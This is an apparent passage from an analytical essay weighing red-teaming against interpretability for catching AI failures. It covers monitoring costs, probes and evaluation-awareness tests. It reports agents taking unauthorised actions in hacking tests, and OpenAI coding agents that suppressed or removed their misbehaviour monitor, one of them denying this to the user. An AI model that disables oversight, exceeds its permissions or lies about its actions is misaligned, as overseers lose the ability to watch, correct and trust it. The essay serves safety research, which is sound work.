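The circumstances were often unusual as well. Half of the entries in the table come from hacking tests with normal safeguards switched off. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure in such a test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. AISI saw unauthorised actions in 8% of its runs, but some of those runs contained a mistake that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. We can therefore infer little about ordinary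 use from these rates.

None of the failures in the table was found by examining a model's internals, and this is the hardest result to interpret. Companies test every model and log most runs, whereas tracing a single behaviour through a network is slow, specialised work. If nobody examined the internals during these incidents, interpretability had no chance to find the failures. The table is therefore weak evidence that interpretability cannot find serious failures, but it does show that interpretability isn't yet part of how companies usually find them.

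### Using tests and internals together

Beyer and Lemberger's results suggest that using test generators and model checkers together may add little to the best single tool. On their hardware programs, VeriFuzz, the best tool, found 319 bugs, while all the tools together found 342. Pooling the tools' results improved on the best one in only 5 of 13 categories, and never by much. Beyer and Lemberger explain that most of the tools already combine several techniques, as VeriFuzz does with its solver and fuzzer.

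The equivalent for AI would be a red team and an interpretability team that use each other's results instead of writing separate reports. A model's internals can suggest what to test, as the features about regulation did for the agent in AuditBench.

Tests can also check explanations. Suppose a model has passed every safety test, and researchers find a feature in it that seems to represent "this is an evaluation". They could suppress the feature and run the tests again. If the model misbehaves, its good results may have depended on recognising the tests, though the researchers would have to check that the suppression hadn't just damaged the model. If nothing changes, either the model wasn't relying on recognising the tests or the feature doesn't represent what they thought.

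A model's internals might also reduce the time people spend reviewing alarms. A judge that flags 9 dangerous transcripts in a million along with 10,000 harmless ones leaves people with about 830 hours of reading. Suppose developers add a probe, a simple detector trained on the model's activations, that flags 80% of dangerous transcripts and 5% of harmless ones. If its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, both will flag about 7 of the dangerous transcripts and 500 of the harmless ones. Reading only those takes about 42 hours and misses the other two dangerous transcripts. But if the same harmless transcripts, such as scenes from a novel, trigger both the judge and the probe, most of the saving disappears.

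OpenAI plans to combine the methods to investigate a failure it disclosed in October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work weakened the system that watches for misbehaviour. One agent had the monitor's alerts suppressed. The other removed the monitor from the software it was moving and denied it when the user asked. The disclosure makes an earlier METR finding less reassuring: no agent in METR's catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

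OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents didn't understand why monitoring matters or have a specific tendency to avoid it. It plans three kinds of experiment.

- Paired evaluations compare the agent on matched tasks. For example, one version of a task might include a misbehaviour monitor that gets in the way, and the other an equally inconvenient tool for recording errors. An agent that removes both equally often is probably careless. If it removes the monitor in 8% of runs and the other tool in 1%, carelessness is a poor explanation.
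- Resampling restarts the agent many times from the same point. This shows whether the decision was a fluke or something the agent does regularly in that situation.
- Probing examines the activations. It might show, for instance, whether the model was representing the monitor as a form of oversight when it decided to remove it.

This design is sensible because its two methods are less likely to mislead in the same direction. The behavioural experiments could mislead if the agent recognised them as tests, and the probe could mislead if its label were wrong. The design is still only a plan, and OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation of what the agents did.

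### Where people recommend putting the effort

Few participants in this debate want to fund a single method. Hatfield-Dodds and Nanda both argue for a mix. Amodei comes closest to championing one method, since he hopes for a reliable scan of models' internals.

The organisations behind the summer's incidents have been more specific about their own plans. OpenAI's plan consists of security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. In its report, OpenAI also urges organisations to have AI red-team agents continually try to break the security rules their systems are supposed to enforce, which is close to fuzzing against a specification. Anthropic intends to monitor test transcripts more continuously, improve its investigation tools and check its vendors more rigorously. AISI is adding network controls, real-time monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

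Much of this effort goes into containing agents and noticing what they do, which people tend to overlook when they debate red-teaming and interpretability. The plans address the incidents that prompted them, so they may neglect other dangers. Still, the priority seems right for now. Several of the worst failures had already happened in tests, but the testers lacked a way to recognise them promptly and someone who would act on the alarm, so another million runs would have produced more unread transcripts.

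Better logs won't expose a model that has learned the wrong goal but behaved well so far, because the logs contain no misbehavior. There are fewer alternatives to reading a model's internals for this problem than for any other, which is a better reason to fund that work than anything in the record of verified software.
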